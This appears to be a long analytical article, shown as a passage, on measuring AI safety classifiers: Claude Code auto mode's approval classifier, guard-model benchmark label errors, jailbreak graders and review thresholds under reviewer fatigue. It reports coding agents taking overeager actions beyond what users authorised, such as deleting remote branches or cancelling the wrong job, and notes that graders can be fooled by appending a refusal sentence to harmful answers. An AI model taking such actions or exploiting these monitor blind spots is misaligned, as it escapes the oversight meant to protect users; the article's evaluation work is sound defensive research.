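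The classifier blocked 27 of the 91 unsafe actions that reached it (30%) and 22 of the 69 safe ones (32%), so a block carried practically no information about whether the action was authorised. Retries explain some of this, because agents repeated blocked restart commands one at a time and each repeat counted as another false alarm. Across all actions outside the restart job, auto mode blocked 19% of the unsafe ones and 13% of the safe ones, which is slightly better than chance.

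Changing the threshold would not have fixed this, because it would only have traded misses for false alarms. Both error rates were far higher in the stress test than in Anthropic's March figures, so the classifier was much worse at separating safe cases from unsafe ones. This is expected when the right answer depends on who owns a job and the classifier doesn't receive the output that shows the owner. Ji and colleagues stress that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately used cases close to the boundary of what the user had authorised.

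The labels in this test are reasonably reliable. Claude Opus applied fixed rules to decide whether each action was safe, and a human who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels lowers the miss rate only to 79.6%. That check reverses too few labels, because the same rate of disagreement over all 253 actions would mean about 30 doubtful ones. But even if all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%. The greater limitations are that the test used one agent and four artificial jobs, and dates from April, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context.

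Here are the published miss rates side by side:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic exfiltration (Anthropic, March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after strengthening (August) | not reported | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier checked (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 70% |
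| Ambiguous tasks, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

Auto mode's overall miss rate in use is the average of its miss rates for each kind of dangerous action, weighted by how often each kind occurs. If nine dangerous actions in ten resembled Anthropic's 52 and one in ten resembled the ambiguous tasks, auto mode would miss about 23%. With an even split, it would miss 49%. Nobody has published the real mix. The ambiguous share may not be small, because Anthropic's own examples of dangerous behaviour closely resemble the tasks that Ji and colleagues wrote. They include cancelling a job with a similar name and deleting remote branches after a vague request. The 52 real actions are the best available sample of the mix, though there are doubts about how they were collected.

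*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests of auto mode on two sets of coding tasks, with other companies' models as both agent and classifier. The results therefore test Anthropic's design more than the product its customers use. On 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, against 19.7% with no approval step. On 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command had harmful code behind it, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. A task can also end safely because the agent never attempts anything dangerous, so these figures are not miss rates. The runs without approval also used different surrounding software, so not all of the difference is due to the classifier.

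Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. If a classifier receives the same text for both versions, it can't tell them apart at any threshold. Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with their own system, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the approving model a report of what changed. They kept the same agent and approving model. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the share of harmless twins in which the command was blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. Wu and colleagues built both the system and the tasks, and they didn't test it against attackers who tried to adapt to it.

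## When the reference labels are wrong: guard benchmarks and clinical review

Every miss rate for auto mode depends on someone's judgement of which actions were dangerous. In the test by Ji and colleagues, a human checker disagreed with six of fifty such judgements. When harmful events are rare, even a much lower rate of wrong labels can make a good flag look useless. A bad flag can also look perfect if it makes the same mistakes as the labellers.

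### Three kinds of label error

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) classifies label errors by what makes them likely. Some errors are completely random, as when a tired labeller clicks the wrong button. Others depend on the class, as when labellers told to be cautious mark harmless messages as harmful more often than the reverse. In the most general case, the chance of an error depends on the content, so errors concentrate on ambiguous cases, such as a novelist's question about poisons. Chibane and colleagues expect random errors to be fairly easy to fix and errors on difficult cases to be harder, since a second labeller may well get the same cases wrong.

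When events are rare, even random labelling errors produce many more false positives than false negatives. Suppose 1,000 of a million cases are events, and a labeller gets a random 1% of all the cases wrong. The labeller misses ten events and marks 9,990 non-events as events. About 91% of the cases labelled as events are then harmless, although 99% of all the labels are right.

### How wrong labels change measured sensitivity

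As before, π is the prevalence, *s* the flag's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate. Let *u* be the share of real events that the labellers overlook, and *w* the share of non-events that they wrongly mark as events. Among *N* cases, the labellers mark π(1 − *u*)*N* real events and (1 − π)*wN* non-events as events. If the flag's errors are independent of the labellers' errors, it fires on a share *s* of the real events and a share *f* of the non-events. The apparent sensitivity is therefore

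$$\frac{s\,\pi(1-u) + f\,(1-\pi)w}{\pi(1-u) + (1-\pi)w}$$

This is a weighted average of *s* and *f*, where the weight on *s* is the share of event labels that are correct. When most event labels are wrong, the measured sensitivity is closer to the false-alarm rate than to the true sensitivity.

Take a million cases with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a flag with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, and labellers who overlook 10% of events and wrongly mark 1% of non-events:

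| | Labelled as events | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 900 | 810 |
| Non-events | 9,990 | 100 |
| Total | 10,890 | 910 |

The flag catches 90% of real events but appears to catch only 910 of the 10,890 labelled events, or 8.4%. A perfect flag would score slightly lower, at 8.3%, because it would fire on all 900 real events in that group and none of the mislabelled cases. On a balanced test set, the same flag and labellers would give an apparent sensitivity of 89%, so a developer could easily conclude that the labels were good enough.

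Nearly all the damage comes from non-events with the wrong label. If the labellers overlooked 10% of events and made no other mistakes, measured sensitivity would still be 90%. Here is the effect of varying the share of non-events they wrongly mark:

| Non-events wrongly marked as events | Event labels that are correct | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 43% |
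| 0.01% | 90% | 81% |
| None | 100% | 90% |

The share of mislabeled non-events therefore has to be much smaller than the prevalence. Label errors change the measured false-alarm rate far less. In the example it is 1.01% instead of 1%, because almost every case labeled a non-event really is one.

Most of the apparent misses are harmless cases with wrong labels. If a developer took the 8.4% figure at face value and lowered the threshold to catch more harmful cases, most of the apparent gain in sensitivity would come from new false alarms.

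If the developer knew both label error rates exactly, they could calculate the true sensitivity. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference, lists seven statistical methods for such corrections. But when events are rare, small errors in the assumed rates can change the result greatly. In the example, a developer who thought that labellers wrongly marked 0.9% of non-events as events, instead of 1%, would calculate a sensitivity of 43%. One who thought it was 1.1% would calculate a negative number of real events.

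*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for signs of stroke in head scans, handles this uncertainty by recalculating accuracy under many assumed combinations of label error rates. It discards any combination that gives negative counts and reports how many remain. The researchers had to assume the error rates because their data set held only the labels that the two readers had settled on together, so they could not measure how often the readers had disagreed. Keeping each reader's original label would have made that possible.

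### When the flag and the labellers make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that a flag is no more likely to miss a real event that labellers overlooked than one they caught, and no more likely to fire on a non-event that they mislabelled than on one they labelled correctly. In practice, both errors are often more likely on the cases labellers got wrong, because the same cases are hard for both the labellers and the flag to classify.

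Errors that the flag shares with the labellers make it look more accurate than it is. In the example, the flag and the labellers have the same error rates, so they could in principle pick out the same 10,890 cases. The flag would then appear to have 100% sensitivity and no false alarms, although it would miss 100 real events and 92% of its flags would be wrong. If only half of the flag's false alarms fell on mislabelled cases, and its misses were still independent of the labellers' misses, its apparent sensitivity would be 53%. The same flag can have an apparent sensitivity of 8%, 53% or 100%, depending only on how much its errors overlap with the labellers'.

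A classifier and the reference labels are likely to share errors when the people who labelled the test also labelled the classifier's training data, or when similar language models do both the flagging and the labelling. Shared errors can also distort comparisons between flags. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference usually had a limited effect on the measured difference in sensitivity between two medical tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not. A benchmark could similarly favour a classifier that learned the benchmark annotators' habits over one that learned from other data.

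### The HaloGuard audit

A guard model is a classifier that screens messages to or from a language model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences, introduces two guards that screen users' prompts. The report tests them on seven public benchmarks, which are sets of prompts with labels such as "harmful" or "safe". The smaller guard missed 9.5% of the prompts labelled harmful and raised false alarms on 4.3% of those labelled safe.

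The developers suspected that many of these failures were really label errors. They took 1,420 failures from two rounds of English-language testing and judged each against their constitution, the written rules from which they had generated the guards' training data:

| Verdict | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabel (the guard was right) | 731 | 51.5% |
| Genuine error (the guard was wrong) | 648 | 45.6% |
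| Controversial (the rules do not settle it) | 41 | 2.9% |

Mislabels made up 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. These shares imply that about 930 of the 1,420 failures were misses and 490 were false alarms. After the developers corrected the mislabels, the smaller guard's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and the larger guard's fell from 9.6% to 3.4%. However, the report elsewhere gives the larger guard's uncorrected miss rate as 7.7%.

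Some of the relabelling is convincing. Few people would consider "Tell me a joke about men" harmful, or take a request for a world domination plan seriously. Other cases are more doubtful. The developers count a Spanish prompt asking how to "stalk" photos on Facebook as safe because looking at public photos is legal, but another reviewer could reasonably disagree.

*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the gap between 77% and 3% to annotators' tendency to label borderline prompts harmful. The reviewers clearly weren't just siding with the guard, because they ruled against it on nearly all of the false alarms. But they judged most prompts safe in both groups, and more than 80% across all the failures. We would expect the same pattern if the constitution were simply more permissive than the benchmarks' rules. The 3.1% is therefore a miss rate by the developers' definition of harm, and a company with stricter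 rules would get a higher one. If the constitution wrongly permits something, the guard has probably learned to pass it, and a reviewer who follows the same constitution will agree.

The developers also reviewed only the cases where the guard and the benchmark disagreed. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says it is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. When the guard and the annotators make the same mistake, the case counts as a success and nobody reviews it.

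On 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled safe, the smaller guard would have 95 apparent misses and 43 apparent false alarms. If the audit's shares applied to all of these failures, 73 of the misses and one of the false alarms would be mislabels. Correcting them would give a miss rate of 2.4% and a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. If annotators had also wrongly labelled another 73 harmless prompts as harmful, and the guard had flagged them, the benchmark would count these false alarms as catches. Counting them correctly would raise the false-alarm rate to 10%. Similarly, if 2% of the 957 prompts that both the annotators and the guard considered safe were actually harmful, the guard would have 19 more misses, and its miss rate would rise from 2.4% to 4.3%.

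*HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected figures conservative because it still counts controversial and unreviewed failures as errors. In one round of testing, the unreviewed failures were 37% of the false alarms and 26% of the misses. Reviewing them might well improve the figures, but reviewing the cases where the guard agreed with the reference label could only make them worse. Without reviewing a sample of those cases, it isn't clear which effect is larger.

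The fall in the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2% after correction is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. The report attributes almost all of the fall to relabelled misses being added to the safe prompts, which enlarges the denominator. That would require about a third more safe prompts. The relabelled misses are only about 7% of the prompts labelled harmful, so harmful prompts would have to outnumber safe ones by nearly five to one. The guard would then have about ten apparent misses for each apparent false alarm, but the reviewed failures contain only about two. Averaging over benchmarks with very different mixes of harmful and safe prompts might explain the discrepancy, but the 3.2% is weak evidence until the developers show the calculation.

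The corrections also make guards harder to compare. They raise the smaller guard's average F1 score from 90.9 to 95.3, while the best competing model in the report scores 87.0 without correction. That competitor presumably lost points on some of the same mislabelled prompts, so the fair comparison is between the uncorrected scores, 90.9 and 87.0.

*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a joint-fluid infection test, is more careful. The researchers investigated disagreements with the reference method and published what they found, but did not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" in place of sensitivity and specificity when the reference is imperfect. In those terms, the smaller guard has 90.5% positive agreement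 with the benchmark labels, which does not show whether the guard or the benchmark is right about the other 9.5% of cases labeled positive.

### How well graders agree with people

Many safety tests use a grader to decide whether a model's answer was harmful, so the grader's errors become label errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders with people on 596 model answers to harmful requests. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One of the graders was a classifier built for this task, and the other three were general language models that had to answer yes or no. The last column below follows from Gao's other figures:

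| Grader | Sensitivity | Precision | Answers called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A developer would report that 3% of the attacks had succeeded if they used the smallest Qwen model as the grader, and 53% if they used the classifier. High precision did not prevent this gap, because a grader can be right nearly every time it calls an answer harmful and still miss most of the harmful answers. If only 1 in 1,000 answers were harmful, the classifier's false-alarm rate of about 16% would cut its precision from 84% to 0.6%.

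The three language models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models with tuned instructions may well do much better. The 596 answers also come from a set that researchers built to validate a classifier, which may favour the classifier in the comparison.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, had the opposite problem. They tested whether models give dangerous advice after reading misleading documents on subjects such as health and finance. Compared with human labels, their graders overstated the rate of dangerous answers by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, with false-alarm rates between 24% and 50%. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.12 and 0.38. Kappa is the amount by which two labellers agree more often than chance would predict, divided by the largest amount possible:

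$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means agreement is perfect. Chance agreement is high when events are rare, so two labellers who each mark 1% of cases at random will agree about 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

Qwen2.5-3B was one of the graders that overstated danger, yet it overlooked 94% of the harmful answers in Gao's test. Gao asked it whether an answer complied with a harmful request, while Yu and colleagues asked it to rate danger from 0 to 3 and counted a rating of 2 or more as dangerous. A grader's error rates depend on the instructions and the material as well as the model, so a developer has to measure them again for each new use.

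Yu and colleagues accept that their absolute rates are unreliable and rely on comparisons instead. This worked in one case, where telling a model that it could express uncertainty reduced dangerous answers by 48% according to the smallest grader, 37% according to a larger one and 33% according to people. According to the smallest grader, a different instruction more than tripled a model's rate of dangerous answers, but the human labels did not confirm this. A grader's errors cancel out in a comparison only if the grader makes them equally often on both sides, and an instruction that changes a model's style may change how often the grader is wrong.

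People can make the same mistakes as graders. To fool the graders, Gao added harmless text, such as a sentence refusing the request, to harmful answers. Two people then checked 80 answers on which this had worked. They disagreed about five, and in two of those the refusal sentence had misled the dissenting person.

### Estimating how many ChatGPT users are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% show suicidal planning or intent. Both are far rarer than the events in guard benchmarks. OpenAI also found explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages.

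OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) reports more than one billion weekly users. If the 2025 shares still hold, at least 700,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and at least 1.5 million show indicators of suicidal planning. The benchmark can't be used to update those shares. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 28.3% of the benchmark's 1,215 synthetic conversations are emergencies, and that its mix of topics does not represent how often they come up in ChatGPT.

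Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reports that researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto later used an automated tool to analyse almost 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found severe potential for "reality distortion" in about one in 1,300, or 0.08%. This is close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but the similarity doesn't confirm either figure, because the first is a share of conversations in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs and OpenAI's is a share of users who may already be ill.

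OpenAI's October post gives no sensitivity or false-alarm rate for its estimates. Its estimate for psychosis and mania is 70 in every 100,000 weekly users. Wrongly counting one in every 2,900 unaffected users would account for half of those 70, and one in every 1,400 would account for all of them. If the method instead makes no false alarms but catches only half of the affected users, the true number is 140. To show that false alarms contribute less than a tenth of the estimate, OpenAI would need to demonstrate a false-alarm rate below 0.007%. By the rule of three, that would take a test on about 43,000 correctly labelled unaffected users with no false alarms.

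Counting users instead of messages makes this harder. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, and a typical user sends 50 messages a week, a false-alarm rate of 0.001% per message becomes about 0.05% per user. That is 50 of the 70 users counted per 100,000.

The clinicians' 71–77% agreement rate doesn't settle how wrong the estimates could be, because OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether a model's response was desirable, not whether the user was showing signs of illness. The conversations were also deliberately difficult, and people agree much more often on easier questions. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) reports 99.0% agreement on whether a conversation was about mental health. But even a 1% disagreement rate is 14 times the 0.07% estimate, so how wrong the estimate could be depends on which cases people disagree about.

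Suppose an automated system flags 100 of 100,000 users and two clinicians review each flagged user. Each clinician confirms 70, and they agree on 74% of the cases, near the middle of OpenAI's range. Both confirm 57 users, and at least one confirms 83. Depending on how the developer resolves disagreements, the estimate is between 0.057% and 0.083% of users, up to about a fifth below or above the 0.07% that either clinician's reviews alone would give.

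Disagreement about users whom the system did not flag could matter far more. Suppose that another 200 of the 100,000 users write things that a third of clinicians would count as possible signs. A clinician who reviewed everyone would then find 67 more users on average, and the estimate would nearly double to 0.14%. These numbers are invented, but they show why agreement on flagged conversations is weak evidence that the total is accurate. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can still show that a problem deserves attention, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to refer a particular user to the police.

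### Better labels and their limits

Taking the majority vote of several labellers greatly reduces random errors. If three people label every case in the running example, the share of non-events wrongly marked as events falls from 1% to 0.03%, and the share of events overlooked falls from 10% to 2.8%. The flag's apparent sensitivity rises from 8.4% to 69%. These figures assume the three labellers make their mistakes independently.

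If the errors concentrate on ambiguous cases, adding labellers may not help. Suppose 2% of non-events are ambiguous and each labeller gets half of those wrong, so each again wrongly marks 1% of all non-events as events. A majority vote will also get about half of the ambiguous cases wrong, however many labellers take part, so the rate stays at 1% and apparent sensitivity stays near 9%. Clearer rules for those cases would help more than extra labellers.

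A developer who rechecks labels should include cases where the flag and the original label agreed, and should hide both from the reviewer, who might otherwise defer to one of them. In most deployed systems, people review the flagged cases and few or no others. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same problem in medicine, where patients who test positive are more likely to get the reference check. Leaving out the unchecked patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) look too low.

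With rare events, the distortion is large. In a million cases with 100 events, the same flag, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, would catch 90 events and miss ten. If reviewers check every flagged case and a random 1% of the others, they will find the 90 caught events and, on average, 0.1 of the missed ones. Sensitivity would appear to be 99.9% and the false-alarm rate 50% if calculated from the checked cases alone. The developer can correct for this by counting each unflagged case in the sample as a hundred cases. But about nine times in ten, the sample will contain no missed events, and the corrected sensitivity will be 100%. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold should find more of the missed events if they tend to score in that range.

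A developer can add a "disputed" class for cases that reasonable people label differently, and calculate each rate twice, counting the disputed cases first as events and then as non-events. Suppose that a test has 1,000 clear events, of which the flag catches 900, and 2,000 disputed cases, of which it flags 500. Sensitivity is 47% if all of the disputed cases are events and 90% if none are. The range can be this wide because disputed cases can easily outnumber clear events when prevalence is low. A developer could also improve its figures by moving embarrassing failures into the disputed class, so somebody else should decide what belongs there. Adding the class also doesn't settle whether the flag should fire on disputed cases in use.

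Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, separates clear from unclear cases when it defines what to measure. Its August 2026 evaluation simulated more than 50,000 conversations between AI models and users in mental-health crises, and scored 14 behaviours defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the other seven, such as helping with creative writing about suicide, are less clear-cut. Readers who distrust the less clear-cut measures can still use the others.

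Software can also search for wrong labels. The methods that Chibane and colleagues studied train a model on the labelled data, then give each label a trust score, which is low when the model rates the label as unlikely. People can recheck the labels with low scores, or the developer can remove those cases. But a correctly labelled but unusual case looks much like a mislabelled one, and when events are rare, every event is unusual. In a small demonstration, Chibane and colleagues made one class 10% of the data and mislabelled five cases in each class. The ten cases with the lowest trust scores all came from the rare class. When they calibrated the model first, the method picked out suspicious cases from both classes. Calibration also improved results on a benchmark built from 19 data sets.

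At 1 in 1,000, the imbalance is a hundred times greater than in that demonstration, and automatically removing cases with low trust scores could delete most of the real events. Using the scores to choose which labels people recheck is safer. But if the model has learned the labellers' mistakes, it will give those wrong labels high trust scores, and nobody will recheck them.

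## Choosing a threshold when human reviewers are few

Even with perfect labels, a developer has to decide how high a score must be before a person looks at the case. A lower threshold catches more events but gives reviewers more false alarms, and a tired reviewer may start approving everything. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) examines this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying code. Fixed rules score the clear cases for risk from 0 to 100, and a language model scores the rest. Actions below the threshold run automatically, and the others wait for a person's approval.

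Turan labelled 42 of the actions safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as too dangerous to run. If the last two groups count as events, prevalence is 66%, which is high because Turan deliberately filled the set with hard cases: 54 ambiguous actions, 23 disguised ones and 16 that look alarming but are mostly harmless. The labels are also one person's judgement. Three simulated reviewers, which were language models given different instructions, agreed only moderately about the same actions (kappa 0.52). The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The reviewers' majority verdict matched Turan's label 74% of the time, so about a quarter of the labels are open to dispute.

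### Setting the threshold by cost

The break-even rule for auto mode works for any flag. The rule is to flag a case when the probability that it is an event is above $C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, where $C_{FP}$ measures how bad a false alarm is and $C_{FN}$ how bad a miss is. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%.

The same rule picks out a point on the ROC curve. With prevalence π, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the average cost per case is

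$$(1-\pi)\,f\,C_{FP} + \pi\,(1-s)\,C_{FN}$$

Lowering the threshold slightly raises both *f* and *s*. It is worthwhile as long as the saving from extra catches exceeds the cost of extra false alarms, so the best threshold is where the slope of the curve is

$$\frac{ds}{df} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

At a cost ratio of 500, the ROC curve's slope at the best threshold should be 0.002 on balanced data, but about 20 when 1 case in 10,000 is an event. An ROC curve is steepest at its left edge, where the threshold is high, so rarer events call for a higher threshold on the raw score. For the bell-curve classifier in the first section, with an area under the curve of 0.99, the best threshold flags 60% of non-events on balanced data and 0.53% when 1 case in 10,000 is an event. The probability threshold is 0.2% in both situations, because a calibrated probability already accounts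 for prevalence.

In Turan's case, the penalty is 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for letting an action run that needed approval, and 50 for letting one of the 31 most dangerous actions run. Escalating one of those 31 also carries a penalty of 1, so letting it run instead adds 49. Escalating all 42 safe actions adds only 42. A single very dangerous action with a very low score can therefore make escalating almost everything the policy with the lowest total penalty. Turan found this with Claude Haiku as the scorer. With the stronger Claude Sonnet, the threshold with the lowest total penalty was 10, which let a few actions run.

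Turan attributes this result to the chosen costs, but the mix of actions matters just as much. Suppose only 1 action in 1,000 were very dangerous and the rest were safe. Letting everything run would then cost 0.05 per action on average, and escalating everything would cost 1. Escalating an action would be worthwhile only if its score raised the odds of danger about twentyfold.

### Setting the threshold by limit

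People often can't agree on how serious a miss is, but can agree on what rate of one kind of error they will tolerate. The developer then fixes that rate and minimises the rate of the other kind. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach.

Turan applies it with a limit of zero misses, which requires escalating about 100% of the safe actions. A zero limit is fragile because the event with the lowest score determines the threshold, and that event's label may be among the quarter that are disputed. Meeting the limit also doesn't establish that the true miss rate is zero. By the rule of three, no misses among 83 events is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.6%. Tolerating some misses can greatly reduce the reviewer's workload. A threshold of 10 escalates 88% of the safe actions, and a threshold of 35 escalates 26%.

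Limits on false alarms are easier to check than limits on misses, because non-events are plentiful. Anthropic uses a false-alarm limit for the classifiers that block requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds during development so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then compared designs by how much harmful material each one let through. This applies the Neyman–Pearson approach to choosing between classifiers as well as to setting a threshold.

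They also measured how often four versions refused requests in Anthropic's production traffic:

| Version | Refusals in production |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% |
| Final system | 0.050% |

An earlier version in 2025 refused 0.38%. The rates in the table are all below the 0.1% target, probably because production traffic differs from WildChat. If Anthropic were willing to refuse 0.1% of production requests, it could lower the thresholds and catch more harmful requests.

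The figure for the final system comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, during which the classifiers ran without affecting users. It includes both correct and incorrect refusals, so the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, but precision can't be determined from it. The final system has two stages, like auto mode. A probe on the model's internal activations sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges end in a refusal. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation.

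### Setting the threshold by capacity

Unlike an automatic refusal, a review needs a person, so the number of flags is limited by how many cases the team can review. If a team can review 500 of 10 million cases a day, it can flag 0.005% of them. The developer sets the threshold at the score that only 0.005% of cases exceed. This requires no labels and no estimate of how bad each kind of error is.

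Limited review capacity also limits sensitivity. If 1 case in 10,000 is an event, there are 1,000 events a day, and reviewers could check only half of them even if the flag were perfect. In Turan's set, a reviewer who could handle only 25 actions would leave at least 58 of the 83 events (about 70%) unchecked.

With a fixed threshold, the number of flags varies around 500 from day to day. If cases are independent, the standard deviation is about 22, and the team will have more flags than it can handle on roughly half of all days. When cases can wait until the end of the day, the team can avoid this problem by reviewing the 500 with the highest scores, but an agent waiting for permission needs an answer sooner.

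### When the three thresholds disagree

Here are all three thresholds for the bell-curve classifier, with 10 million cases a day, 1,000 of them events. The last column counts each miss as 500 false alarms:

| Threshold set by | False-alarm rate | Events caught | False alarms | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.53% | 769 | 53,000 | 1.4% | 169,000 |
| A 0.1% false-alarm limit | 0.1% | 579 | 10,000 | 5.5% | 220,000 |
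| A capacity of 500 reviews | 0.003% | 228 | 272 | 46% | 386,000 |

Doing nothing would cost 500,000, so even the capacity threshold is worth using. But a team of this size can't use either of the other two thresholds for human review, whatever the costs.

The gap between the capacity threshold and the break-even probability shows how valuable additional reviewers would be. At the capacity threshold, the next case in line has about a 21% chance of being an event, a hundred times the break-even probability of 0.2%. Reviewing it would be worth about as much as avoiding 100 false alarms, or more than eight hours of work if each false alarm takes five minutes. A developer who believes the 500-to-1 ratio should therefore hire more reviewers. Refusing to do so is probably a sign that the developer doesn't believe it.

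A limit can reveal a similar inconsistency. At the 0.1% limit, the next unflagged case has about a 1.2% chance of being an event. Stopping there makes sense only if a miss is about 86 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer should either relax the limit or explain why false alarms do more harm than the ratio of 500 implies. For example, a few false alarms may only annoy users, but thousands may drive them away.

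Another option is to respond to flags automatically, without a reviewer. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. When the classifier flags a query, a less capable model answers instead, so a false alarm gives the user a somewhat worse answer but takes no reviewer time. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model in its tests. The reduction came from both a narrower definition of what to block and a better classifier. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no miss rate for either version.

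Sometimes no threshold is acceptable. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as a filter for phishing and spam. When they used a method that kept false alarms within a 1% limit, GPT-4o caught only 56% of the unwanted emails, and they say they would reject it for this use. Hiring reviewers or renegotiating costs wouldn't improve how well its scores separate unwanted emails from legitimate ones.

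### How extra flags can raise the miss rate

So far the reviewer has caught every event that reaches them. Turan instead simulates one who tires. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer recognises an event with probability

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\big)$$

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one until reaching 20%. The table gives Turan's results for three capacities. Its last column is the lowest possible miss rate if the reviewer stopped on reaching capacity:

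| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Missed at the best share | Missed if everything is escalated | Missed if reviews stop at capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% | at least 88% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% | at least 70% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% | at least 40% |

In this model, escalating every action to a human reviewer misses more events than escalating about two-thirds of actions. Stopping when the reviewer starts to tire misses more than either, because a tired reviewer still catches some events that would otherwise go unreviewed. The best number of reviews is therefore well above the point at which the reviewer starts to tire.

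An extra flag raises the miss rate when the attention it takes causes the reviewer to miss more events later than the flag helps catch. Suppose the flag arrives early and the reviewer continues until reliability has fallen from 100% to 20%. Each of the forty later reviews is then two percentage points less reliable than it would have been without the extra flag. In total, the reviewer loses 0.8 catches multiplied by the share of those forty cases that are events, and gains at most one catch multiplied by the extra case's chance of being an event. The extra flag therefore reduces misses only if its case is at least 80% as likely to be an event as the average later case. In the running example, a case at the capacity threshold has a 21% chance of being an event and the average flagged case has a 46% chance, so lowering the threshold for this reviewer would increase misses.

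The order of reviews also affects how many events are missed. If the reviewer took the highest scores first, extra low-scoring flags would come last and could not affect earlier decisions. Escalating more would then never increase misses in Turan's model, although in practice a longer day might leave the reviewer tired the next morning. Turan's figures seem to depend on order. Escalating everything at a capacity of 25 missed 57% of events, but would miss about 52% if events were spread evenly through the list, so they were probably concentrated towards the end. Repeating the simulation with shuffled lists would show how much the order affects the best share to escalate.

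Turan says that the fatigue is an assumption and that no people took part. Anthropic's August study of permission prompts provides some evidence for the general shape, though. The testers' block rate fell by about 70% during a session, close to the 80% fall in Turan's model, but it started at about 17%, not the 100% that Turan assumes. The simulated miss rates are therefore probably too low for any given number of reviews. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which Turan credits with the idea of a tiring reviewer, simulates a warm-up period in which performance improves before it declines. If real reviewers behave that way, sending them very few cases could also make them miss more.

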